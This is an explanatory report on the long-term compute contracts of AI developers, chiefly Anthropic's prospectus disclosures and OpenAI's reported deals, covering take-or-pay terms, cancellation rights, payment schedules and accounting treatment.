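# Long-term compute commitments by AI developers and the risk of forecasting demand years ahead

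## What do AI developers rent, and how long do the contracts outlast a model?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. The two best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both rent most of their compute, meaning the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models and the chips, buildings and power behind it. The contracts run from about three years to twenty, while a developer's best model tends to remain its best for only a few months.

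Anthropic has published the most detailed public account of these contracts, in the prospectus (Form S-1) it released on October 26, 2026 for its stock market listing. The November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so outsiders know its terms mainly from its suppliers' filings and press reports.

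### Chips, training and serving

An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small calculating units that do simple multiplications at the same time. Running a large model is mostly this kind of arithmetic, repeated trillions of times, so these chips suit it better than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. The most widely used are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first made for video games. AMD sells competing GPUs, Google makes the TPU, and Amazon makes Trainium. Anthropic runs its models on all four (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). The chips sit in racks in data centres, whose size the industry measures by the electricity they can draw. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had 43 data centres with a little over 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025 (CoreWeave, *2025 Annual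 Report*). Developers now plan in gigawatts, or thousands of megawatts.

AI developers use compute for training, which includes all the experiments that lead up to a new model, and for serving (or "inference"), which runs a finished model to answer customers' requests. Spending on serving follows the number of customers, while spending on training is a bet on a product that nobody has bought yet. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, found that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving at $2.4 billion, which is consistent with Downing's finding. Their figure for research computing and infrastructure is $9.7 billion,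 more than Downing's whole bill, so the two must be counting different things. Either way, the bill is rising fast. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put it at $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone, using figures from the revised prospectus.

The same chips can usually both train and serve models, and CoreWeave describes its data centres as interchangeable between the two. A developer with fewer customers than it planned for can use the spare chips for research, though they bring in no revenue during that time.

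### Who owns the machines

In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents computing power from a cloud company, which owns chips and data centres and sells access to them over a network. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that all three also invest in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its models.

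AI developers also rent from neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest to have published its accounts in detail. It started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, and it now builds or leases data centres, buys clusters of GPUs from firms such as Dell and rents them out whole, according to Lockwood's profile of the company. SpaceX also rents out AI chips. It built two large clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, which it can use for its own AI models, and it rents part of them to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can end that deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

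Anthropic has recently begun signing separate contracts with the companies in the chain, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces one such deal that includes nearly every type of participant.

Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of systems built on Google's TPU chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle, meaning a company that exists only for this transaction. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo have committed to lend the vehicle $34.5 billion. The vehicle buys the racks as they arrive, leases them to Anthropic and repays the lenders out of the rent. Broadcom, the chip company that supplies the systems alongside Google, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

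Housing the chips takes a second set of contracts. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the deal, TeraWulf provides the land, power connection and permits, and puts up the buildings with $3.2 billion of borrowed money. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, rents the finished halls for an initial ten years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays the building's owner, and Google has agreed to step in under certain conditions if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Power is sometimes arranged separately. Some of the sites Anthropic plans to use will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel.

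Nearly all the money in this arrangement depends on one tenant, Anthropic. The landlord can borrow because the operator has signed a lease, and the operator can sign because it expects Anthropic to pay. This let Anthropic spend only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 while holding, by Global Data Center Hub's reading of the prospectus, about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started.

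### Take-or-pay

Lenders accept a tenant's signed contract as security because of its take-or-pay clause, which requires the tenant to pay for a set quantity even if it uses less. Under a pay-as-you-go contract, the tenant pays only for what it uses.

Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 chips for five years at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour (one chip used for one hour). With 8,760 hours in a year, it owes about $26.3 million a year, or $131 million over the term. If customers use only half the capacity, the developer still owes $26.3 million for the year, so each GPU-hour used effectively costs $6. On pay-as-you-go terms at the same price, it would have owed $13.1 million. If the market price drops to $2 in the third year, a newcomer can rent 1,000 of the same chips for $17.5 million a year while the developer keeps paying $26.3 million.

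Payments usually start when the supplier delivers the capacity, which can be years after the contract is signed. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* compares this delay to a teaser period on a loan, because much of the cash cost of contracts from the 2025 and 2026 boom will not come due until 2027 and 2028.

### How the terms grew longer

Cloud computing began as rental by the hour, with discounts for customers who reserved capacity for a year or a few years. Large companies signed bigger commitments, but Gradient Flow points out that they usually paid for them out of existing businesses, whereas today's largest commitments depend on future revenue and fundraising.

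CoreWeave's contracts have grown longer. The company still offers pay-as-you-go access, but CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1* reports that committed contracts brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024 and that its 2025 prospectus gave their usual length as two to five years. *CoreWeave 2026 Compute Capacity Sold Out*, a summary of remarks by the company's co-founder and chief development officer, puts the typical term at roughly three years in 2024 and four in 2025, with most new contracts running for five years and some for six by 2026. The company's annual report also shows the weighted average length rising from four years to about five during 2025.

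An average like that mostly reflects a few very large contracts. One customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's order backlog at the start of 2025, though by the end of the year no customer accounted for more than 35%. The figures therefore describe what the biggest renters agree to, and a small firm's contracts may be quite different.

CoreWeave's management says contract terms are longer because businesses want capacity they can count on for several years. Longer terms also benefit CoreWeave, which funds most of its expansion with debt supported by take-or-pay contracts.

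### The calendars side by side

Chips and buildings take time to arrive, and each layer of the chain has its own clock.

There is no official measure of how long a model stays in front, but a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives some idea. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model (4.7, 4.8 and 5) that users disliked, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressing them. Chip generations last longer. CoreWeave rents out four Nvidia generations: Ampere (introduced in 2020), Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). They are two years apart, or closer to one if the upgraded Blackwell of 2025 counts as a generation.

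The longest contracts cover buildings, power and the largest cloud deals. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs for ten years from 2026, according to the table of commitments in inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. TeraWulf has disclosed a twenty-year lease on a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky, which it will deliver across 2027 and 2028. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists the lease among the Anthropic arrangements that appear in other companies' filings.

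| Interval or contract | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From one leading model to the next | a few months | Mowshowitz |
| From one Nvidia chip generation to the next | one to two years | CoreWeave |
| From ordering compute to receiving it (Anthropic) | 12 to 18 months | Global Data Center Hub |
| Building a gigawatt-scale data centre | 24 to 36 months | Gradient Flow |
| Typical CoreWeave contract | about five years | CoreWeave |
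| Anthropic's lease on TPU systems | five years | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's cloud agreement with Amazon | ten years | inter.capital |
| Lease on a data-centre building | ten to twenty years | Epoch AI; Cape Fear Advisors |
| Some power and facility contracts (Anthropic) | twenty years | Global Data Center Hub |

A developer that signs a five-year chip lease in December 2026 will receive the chips between December 2027 and the middle of 2028, and will make its last payment in late 2032 or the first half of 2033. If a new model takes the lead every four months, which is a plausible assumption, 18 to 20 models will have done so between the signing and the last payment. At its recent pace, Nvidia will have released about three more generations of chips in that time. A twenty-year power contract lasts as long as four of these chip leases in a row.

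Anthropic handles the longest of these timescales by committing in stages. It secures the building early and delays the larger purchase, the chips, "until our specific compute needs are more certain," according to the prospectus that Cape Fear Advisors quotes. That makes sense because the building can house whatever chips are on sale when it opens, but it doesn't shorten the commitment to the building.

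### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

A contract that outlasts a model can still be worthwhile, because the developer can load the replacement model onto the same racks. Older chips have also held their value so far. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management told investors that prices for earlier generations were at or above their level of years before.

The developer fixes its payments now, but whether they prove worthwhile depends on how good its models are in 2030, what a unit of AI work sells for by then, and how many people want to buy it from this developer. Its own customers have not made matching commitments. Herrera and Kahn found that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has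 been trying to move them onto multi-year deals that offer lower prices in return for a fixed minimum. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

Customers respond quickly to model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, but the increase was $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to Anthropic's models losing ground to competitors. One quarter is thin evidence, and he mentions other possible causes, including a seasonal dip and customers' unease about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model.

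Anthropic has $70.7 billion in obligations due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Four quarters like the third would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than that. The company has about $131 billion in hand, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and will cover the obligations comfortably if it keeps growing at close to its recent rate, but it signed for the capacity expecting growth.

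## How do the contracts work, and who pays if the capacity stands idle?

A developer that signs for compute two years ahead may find, when the machines arrive, that it needs only half of them. The mistake can cost billions of dollars a year or very little, depending on when payments start, how they rise as capacity arrives, what the developer owes if it uses less than it reserved, and how either side can end the contract.

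Anthropic's contract terms vary widely by supplier. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists many of them from the October prospectus, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) updates the cloud figures from the November 2 amendment. The chip lease figure comes from KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story about an earlier draft.

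| Agreement | Amount | Term | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon cloud | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft cloud | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 (June, according to Sean) | Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it; Anthropic can also drop blocks of capacity not yet delivered |
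| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Either side gives 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom chip lease | about $125.2 billion | five years | One side defaults |
| Further capacity on Google's TPU chips | estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery and other conditions |

These amounts change quickly. A confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in late September listed minimums of $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, and up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. By early November, the Microsoft and SpaceX figures had each grown by about 43%.

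Anthropic published some of the contracts among the 33 exhibits to the October filing, including a chip lease and its financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out many of the commercial terms, including the price of each chip pod (a block of linked racks). US rules allow this for information that a company treats as private and considers immaterial to investors. The cloud contracts are not on Rijo's list of exhibits, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

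### Cloud minimums

Under its minimum-commitment contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, Anthropic must spend at least a set sum with each supplier over the life of the contract, "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less with Google or Amazon, it pays that supplier the difference, which the industry calls a true-up. Zinner mentions that some adjustments and exceptions apply.

Anthropic can end these contracts only for an uncured material breach, meaning the supplier has seriously broken the agreement and failed to fix it. A long failure to provide working machines might qualify, but weak demand for Claude would not.

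Spread evenly over seven years and four months, the minimum in Anthropic's contract with Google comes to about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic lost customers to a rival's model, its spending with Google might fall to $8.25 billion in one year, half of the minimum. If Google checks the minimum every year, Anthropic would have to pay another $8.25 billion for computing it did not use, doubling the effective price of the computing it did use.

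If Google checks the minimum only over the whole term, Anthropic would owe nothing extra at the end of the same bad year, but it would still have to spend the remaining $113 billion. If the bad year came first, Anthropic would have to spend about $17.9 billion in each later year instead of $16.5 billion. A slump in 2027 would therefore do little harm as long as demand recovered, but Anthropic would have no time to make up for one in 2033. It is unclear which method applies.

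Spreading the payments evenly is also a simplification. Because payments follow delivery, Anthropic's will start low and climb. Its table of longer-term commitments shows $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, excluding leases that have not started, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Leaving half the capacity idle for a year would therefore cost Anthropic considerably more in 2028 than in 2027.

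Anthropic would probably avoid a large true-up by running research on the spare machines, since that counts as spending with Google. The bad year would then appear in its accounts as higher research spending, and how much it really lost would depend on whether the extra research was worth doing.

By the same yearly method, if Anthropic used only half the capacity, it would pay about $5.5 billion a year for unused computing at Amazon and $3.4 billion at Microsoft. Anthropic could afford one such year. It priced its stock market listing on November 18 at $83 a share, so the 956 million shares it announced it was selling (Anthropic, 2026) come to about $79 billion before fees. Several such years in a row would be harder to afford, and the minimums run into the 2030s.

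Anthropic can also cancel the Microsoft contract block by block for any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This could be useful because, as Sean points out, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Anthropic can wait for a late block if compute is still scarce. If prices have dropped or Anthropic has more compute than it needs, it can cancel the block, and Microsoft has to find another use for the machines.

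### Capacity that either side can cancel

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic through its AI business, SpaceXAI. The terms SpaceX published in June are now out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them with the terms in Anthropic's October filing.

Anthropic's full fee of $1.25 billion a month covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $5.27 for each GPU-hour. SpaceX discounted the fee in May and June while it brought the capacity online, and neither company could give notice in the first three months. If half of the chips had been idle, Anthropic would have paid about $10.50 for each GPU-hour it used.

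The two companies then amended the deal several times. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which is expected in December 2026. The amendments kept the 90-day clause but postponed the earliest date on which either company can give notice, to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the two agreements are the same size, so that each costs $1.55 billion a month, and that in January 2027 Anthropic finds it needs only half of the capacity. It would give notice on the agreement that it can already leave and keep the other. Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exit at the beginning of April, so Anthropic would pay about $4.7 billion for three months of unneeded capacity and nothing for it after that. Without the right to cancel, it would pay $18.6 billion for the idle half over the year,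 and the payments would continue into 2029.

After that, SpaceX bears the cost of any idle machines. It seems comfortable with this. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. That argument holds while the shortage lasts, but customers are most likely to give notice when compute is plentiful, which is when SpaceX would struggle to replace them.

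SpaceX can also end the contract. If another customer offers a higher price, or SpaceX wants the chips for its own models, Anthropic could lose a large part of its capacity with three months' notice.

Flexible capacity also costs more. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received about $5.03 billion from its largest customer that quarter, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

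### Leased chips

In a chip lease, Anthropic rents specific machines instead of buying a service that runs on them. The five-year Broadcom lease, for systems built on Google's TPU chips, is the largest Reuters has described. The draft prospectus put all of Anthropic's Broadcom-related equipment leases at about $161.2 billion, which probably covers more than the five-year lease. Neither side can cancel these leases unless the other defaults.

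Rent is due quarterly. Anthropic's signed leases that have not yet started begin between 2026 and 2028, according to Global Data Center Hub, so the rent will build up over about two years. Once all the chips in the $125.2 billion lease are in place, rent on that lease will average about $25 billion a year. If Anthropic uses only half the chips, it will still owe the full amount, about $12.5 billion of it for idle chips.

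Idle leased chips also cost more than the rent. A cloud company's price covers the building, cooling and staff, but Anthropic has to arrange and pay for the halls that house its leased chips. Switching off half of the racks saves little besides electricity. A cloud minimum may also be less of a burden when better chips come out, because Anthropic can presumably spend the money on whatever the supplier offers by then. The rent on a leased rack stays the same even if a newer rack can do the same work for half the price.

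Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic in place of cash rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent paid this way would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. The notes would let Anthropic get through a year of low use without spending much cash on the lease, but it would owe more in later years.

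Anthropic cannot simply stop paying and return unwanted chips, because defaulting would be very expensive. It warned investors that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately, and that it might then be unable to use all of the $42 billion to pay them. Two years into a five-year lease of this size, the remaining rent would be about $75 billion. The contract might not make all of it due at once, but even a third would equal a normal year's rent.

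### Neoclouds

Neoclouds usually sell their largest customers take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer that uses half of its chips still pays for all of them.

Customers may also have to pay before they receive anything. CoreWeave wrote in its 2025 prospectus that customers on committed contracts typically prepay 15% to 25% of the total value. On the $131 million contract in that example, that would be about $20 million to $33 million. The prepayment counts towards later bills, but if the neocloud failed before delivering the chips, the customer could become a creditor trying to get its money back.

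Neoclouds often sign customers before securing the money or buildings to serve them, and Anthropic's contracts with Nscale, a British neocloud, and Lambda, an American one, allow for that. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Cape Fear Advisors, citing the November amendment, reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

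The risk therefore passes to the customer on delivery. Until then, the neocloud may fail to raise the money, and Anthropic may owe nothing for capacity that is never delivered. Once the chips are running, a customer on take-or-pay terms has to pay for them whether or not it needs them. Anthropic warned investors that its partners' capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". That would be a serious problem if Anthropic were short of compute, but a failed Lambda lease would save it a great deal of money if it had ordered too much.

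Less is public about Anthropic's deal with CoreWeave. CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement in April 2026, and press reports valued it at $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors searched CoreWeave's 2026 SEC filings in July and found no mention of Anthropic.

### Buildings and power

Anthropic's 20-year power and data-centre contracts include annual price increases and take-or-pay payments, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic must also cover uncapped fuel costs.

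An escalator makes a large difference over 20 years. If a data hall costs $100 million in its first year and the price rises by 3% a year, Anthropic would pay about $175 million for the same hall in the twentieth year. The total would be about $2.7 billion, compared with $2 billion at a flat price. The actual percentages in Anthropic's contracts may be higher or lower.

Suppose the hall's generators burn $40 million of gas a year at full load. Anthropic then pays $140 million in the first year. If Anthropic runs the hall at half load, it still owes the $100 million, but the fuel bill falls to about $20 million. It pays $120 million for half as much work, which is 71% more per unit of work. If the price of gas also doubles, the fuel bill returns to $40 million, and Anthropic pays the full $140 million for half the work.

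Under a contract like this, the tenant bears the risks of idle capacity and changing gas prices. As long as the tenant can pay, the landlord or power company is protected from gas prices and earns the same whether the hall is busy or empty. Global Data Center Hub argues that these terms make it possible to finance such power plants, because a gas plant or grid upgrade needs a buyer who will pay for decades.

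Anthropic has also taken on costs outside its own sites. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of a US data-centre provider's contract to buy power, and it has publicly promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of the grid infrastructure needed to supply them. The cost of that promise depends on how much of a price rise is attributed to Anthropic, which could be hard to settle when several companies are building in the same region.

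### Purchases that depend on conditions

Anthropic has agreed to buy more capacity on TPU chips from Google, one of its several suppliers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity arrives, how the companies deploy it, the price and whether they meet certain deployment conditions. It leaves the purchase out of its table of contractual obligations because so much is still uncertain.

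Anthropic's deal with AMD is also unsettled. AMD has committed to supply capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion. The November amendment lists "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms" among the conditions, so the companies may still have to agree on some basic points.

Neither arrangement currently requires Anthropic to pay for idle capacity. Anthropic may not have to pay if a supplier can't deliver, but if the capacity arrives and the companies meet the conditions, it may well have to pay for all of it. Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much Anthropic would pay in 2030 if it used only half the capacity, because the price and quantity are not yet fixed.

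These deals commit Anthropic to the capacity, whereas an option would let the company decide whether to take it. Its suppliers could deliver everything they promised in a year when Anthropic doesn't want the capacity.

### What is public about OpenAI's terms

Outsiders mainly know the headline size of OpenAI's contracts. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure cloud services. Amazon announced a $38 billion, seven-year agreement with OpenAI in November 2025, and in February 2026 the two companies expanded it by $100 billion over eight years.

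Two smaller suppliers have also announced deals. CoreWeave signed three contracts with OpenAI during 2025, worth up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion. Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing through 2028, and press reports put the value at more than $10 billion. The companies may have changed any of these deals since, as Anthropic and SpaceX did when they more than doubled their monthly fee between June and October.

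The announcements do not show what OpenAI would owe if it used only half the capacity. If the Oracle figure is a true minimum, OpenAI would owe about $60 billion a year, including about $30 billion for capacity it did not use. If the figure is a ceiling, or if OpenAI can cancel on short notice, the unused half could cost it almost nothing. CoreWeave's "up to" suggests that its figures are ceilings, but a contract can have both a ceiling and a high minimum.

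Anthropic's experience is a good reason to treat such figures with caution. A press report before its October prospectus put its commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. The prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years, or less than $16 billion a year. Zinner could not tell whether the two figures covered the same agreements. OpenAI's headline numbers could be just as far from what it must pay.

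OpenAI's spending is somewhat better documented. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, show total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. These figures don't show whether OpenAI could have paid less.

US rules generally let OpenAI's suppliers keep their contracts with it private if they signed them in the ordinary course of business, unless the supplier's business substantially depends on them. When SEC staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed its Anthropic agreements, SpaceX answered that it could easily find other customers and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. A supplier with a long, non-cancellable OpenAI contract couldn't make the second argument. Microsoft and Amazon could still argue that they are too large to depend on any one customer, but Oracle and CoreWeave would find that harder.

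## How much has been committed, and how much of it is binding?

When Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, it left the amount of its committed spending blank, writing "more than $[ ]", with the number to follow in an amendment, according to Global Data Center Hub. Reporters had to add up the contracts themselves, and they didn't all include the same ones.

Herrera and Kahn reached $475 billion by adding up cloud contracts. Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and SpaceXAI ($120.5 billion) account for $389.9 billion of that, and these amounts match the October filing. The neoclouds Nscale and Lambda account for nearly all the rest. The article describes $475 billion as a minimum, but the sum includes the cancellable SpaceXAI agreements at their maximum value.

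The same article gives a total of up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. The increase from $475 billion probably comes from the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease and $150 billion for the later purchase of Google's TPU capacity, which together would bring the total to $750.2 billion. Anthropic's own table of obligations omits the TPU purchase, though.

Two earlier totals nearly match, but only by coincidence, because they value the SpaceX deal differently. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up deals that the companies had announced or the press had reported, and counted SpaceX at its original value of $45 billion. Reuters found at least $518 billion, working from a confidential draft of the prospectus that put SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion.

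On November 2, Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion, which covers purchase commitments and leases signed "as of and after" September 30 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, and the final prospectus kept that figure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026).

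### From $105 billion to $900.9 billion

Most of the total consists of purchase commitments, mainly for cloud computing, and leases not yet commenced, which are signed leases on chips or buildings the owner has not yet handed over. Both grew very quickly in 2026.

| Billions of dollars | End of 2025 | June 30, 2026 | November 10 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 54.6 | 265.6 | 449.7 (everything except the leases below) |
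| Leases not yet commenced | 50.2 | 321.4 | 451.2 (as of September 30) |
| Sum | 104.8 | 587.0 | 900.9 |

Only the last sum is Anthropic's own total. The other two were calculated by addition, and Global Data Center Hub warns that Anthropic's measures overlap, so those two sums may be too high. The lease figure in the last column comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), and subtracting it leaves $449.7 billion. That remainder includes purchase commitments Anthropic signed after September 30, and possibly leases that had already started.

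Anthropic's total therefore grew by about $314 billion after June. According to the October filing, new and amended agreements account for about $245 billion of this, and an increase in Google's minimum a week later accounts for another $6.8 billion. Further deals in October and early November, and leases already running in June, could explain much of the remaining $62 billion. The amount left to explain is probably somewhat larger, because Anthropic also paid off some older commitments over the summer.

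The $245 billion and Herrera and Kahn's $475 billion both include the contracts Anthropic signed with Lambda and Nscale in August, which are worth about $80 billion together. Adding the two totals would count those contracts twice.

These columns exclude some large purchases. On November 2, Anthropic estimated that it would pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The October estimate was $25 billion lower and covered only the Google TPU capacity. The AMD deal may explain the difference.

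AIStockWire's tracker puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $671.5 billion. It counts contracts for computing power at face value, including maximum amounts. It lists data-centre leases separately because a company renting a building often resells the space as cloud computing, so counting both contracts could count the same money twice.

### When the payments fall due

Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The second figure should include the first, since EconoTimes describes it as the amount Anthropic will incur before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining payments fall between 2031 and 2045.

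On that reading, Anthropic owes about $381 billion between October 2027 and December 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. If the two amounts were separate, payments would average about $139 billion a year. That would be harder to meet, but the payments would exceed revenue at the third-quarter pace in either case.

Payments after 2030 come to about $449 billion, an average of $30 billion a year over fifteen years. A large part of the money is due in the early 2030s, because the five-year chip leases end between 2031 and 2033 and the three cloud minimums end between 2033 and 2036. Payments in the last years should be mainly for buildings and power.

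(The $451.6 billion due before 2031 is almost the same as the $451.2 billion of leases that had not started by September 30. They are different amounts of money that happen to be close.)

The payment schedule changes as Anthropic signs more contracts. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) gave $69.8 billion for the first twelve months and $447.5 billion to the end of 2030. Late deliveries could also move payments into later years.

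### Why so little of this is on the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. US accounting rules generally treat a company's promise to pay for something it has not yet received differently from a debt for something it has. Three sections of the rules determine where a compute contract appears in the financial statements.

Under ASC 842, a contract is a lease if the customer controls a particular asset, such as a specific set of racks, and the supplier has no real right to swap it for another. When the owner hands over the asset, the customer records a liability for the present value of the remaining fixed payments and a matching asset for the right to use it. Until then, a large lease appears only in the notes to the accounts. Costs that vary with use, such as fuel for a generator, stay out of the liability even after the lease starts.

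ASC 440, the US accounting standard on commitments, covers promises to buy services. Ordinary cloud computing counts as a service because the customer buys processing and doesn't control the machines. The customer records the cost as the supplier provides the service, and payments for future service stay off the balance sheet. For certain long-term purchases that the buyer can't freely cancel, particularly ones that helped the supplier finance its facilities, ASC 440 requires the buyer to disclose the amounts due in each of the next five years in the notes to its financial statements. Separate SEC rules require companies to describe their major future cash needs, which is one reason a prospectus covers more than the notes.

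Suppose a developer agrees to pay $1 billion a year for five years for a cluster of chips. It has to pay the same cash whether it leases the chips or buys the computing as a cloud service, but the liability it records differs. If it leases the chips and has received them, it records a liability of about $3.9 billion at a 9% discount rate, the interest rate on Anthropic's Broadcom notes. If the leased chips haven't arrived, it records no liability and discloses the $5 billion in a note to its financial statements. If it buys the same computing as a cloud service with a $5 billion minimum, it records no liability for future years even after the service begins.

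US accounting rules don't generally require a company to record a loss when a service contract becomes too expensive. International rules do, if the contract's unavoidable costs exceed its benefits. An American developer could therefore be committed to years of overpriced cloud computing and report the excess cost only gradually, as the bills arrive.

OpenAI is an extreme case. At the end of March 2026 it had about $665 billion of purchase commitments but no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), which draws on The Information's review of OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI spent only $46 million on property and equipment that quarter because Microsoft, Oracle and other suppliers buy the machines.

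The $665 billion figure calls for some caution because it is also the amount OpenAI once forecast it would spend on compute by 2030, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. The forecast and the total of signed contracts could be equal by chance, but someone may have confused the two.

Even if Anthropic signs nothing new, it will soon have to record liabilities that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, as owners hand over the chips and buildings in its $451.2 billion of pending leases. It made most of these commitments in 2026, but the balance sheet alone would make it look as though Anthropic had suddenly borrowed heavily.

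Large technology companies also had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by the European Central Bank, which said that these can have much the same economic effects as debt.

### The supplier's side of the same contract

Suppliers report contracted future sales as remaining performance obligations under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue. These include only what a customer has firmly agreed to buy and the supplier has not yet delivered. If a customer can leave without a substantial penalty, the supplier generally counts only sales within the notice period.

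SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is worth up to $120.5 billion, but once both agreements allow termination on notice, only about three months of payments, or $9.3 billion, would be binding at any time.

Outsiders can rarely match a developer's promise to the supplier's accounts, because suppliers usually report one total for all their customers. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google and Amazon included their Anthropic deals in their filings only as part of larger totals. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about its chip financing but called it "a customer" in the SEC filing on the guarantee.

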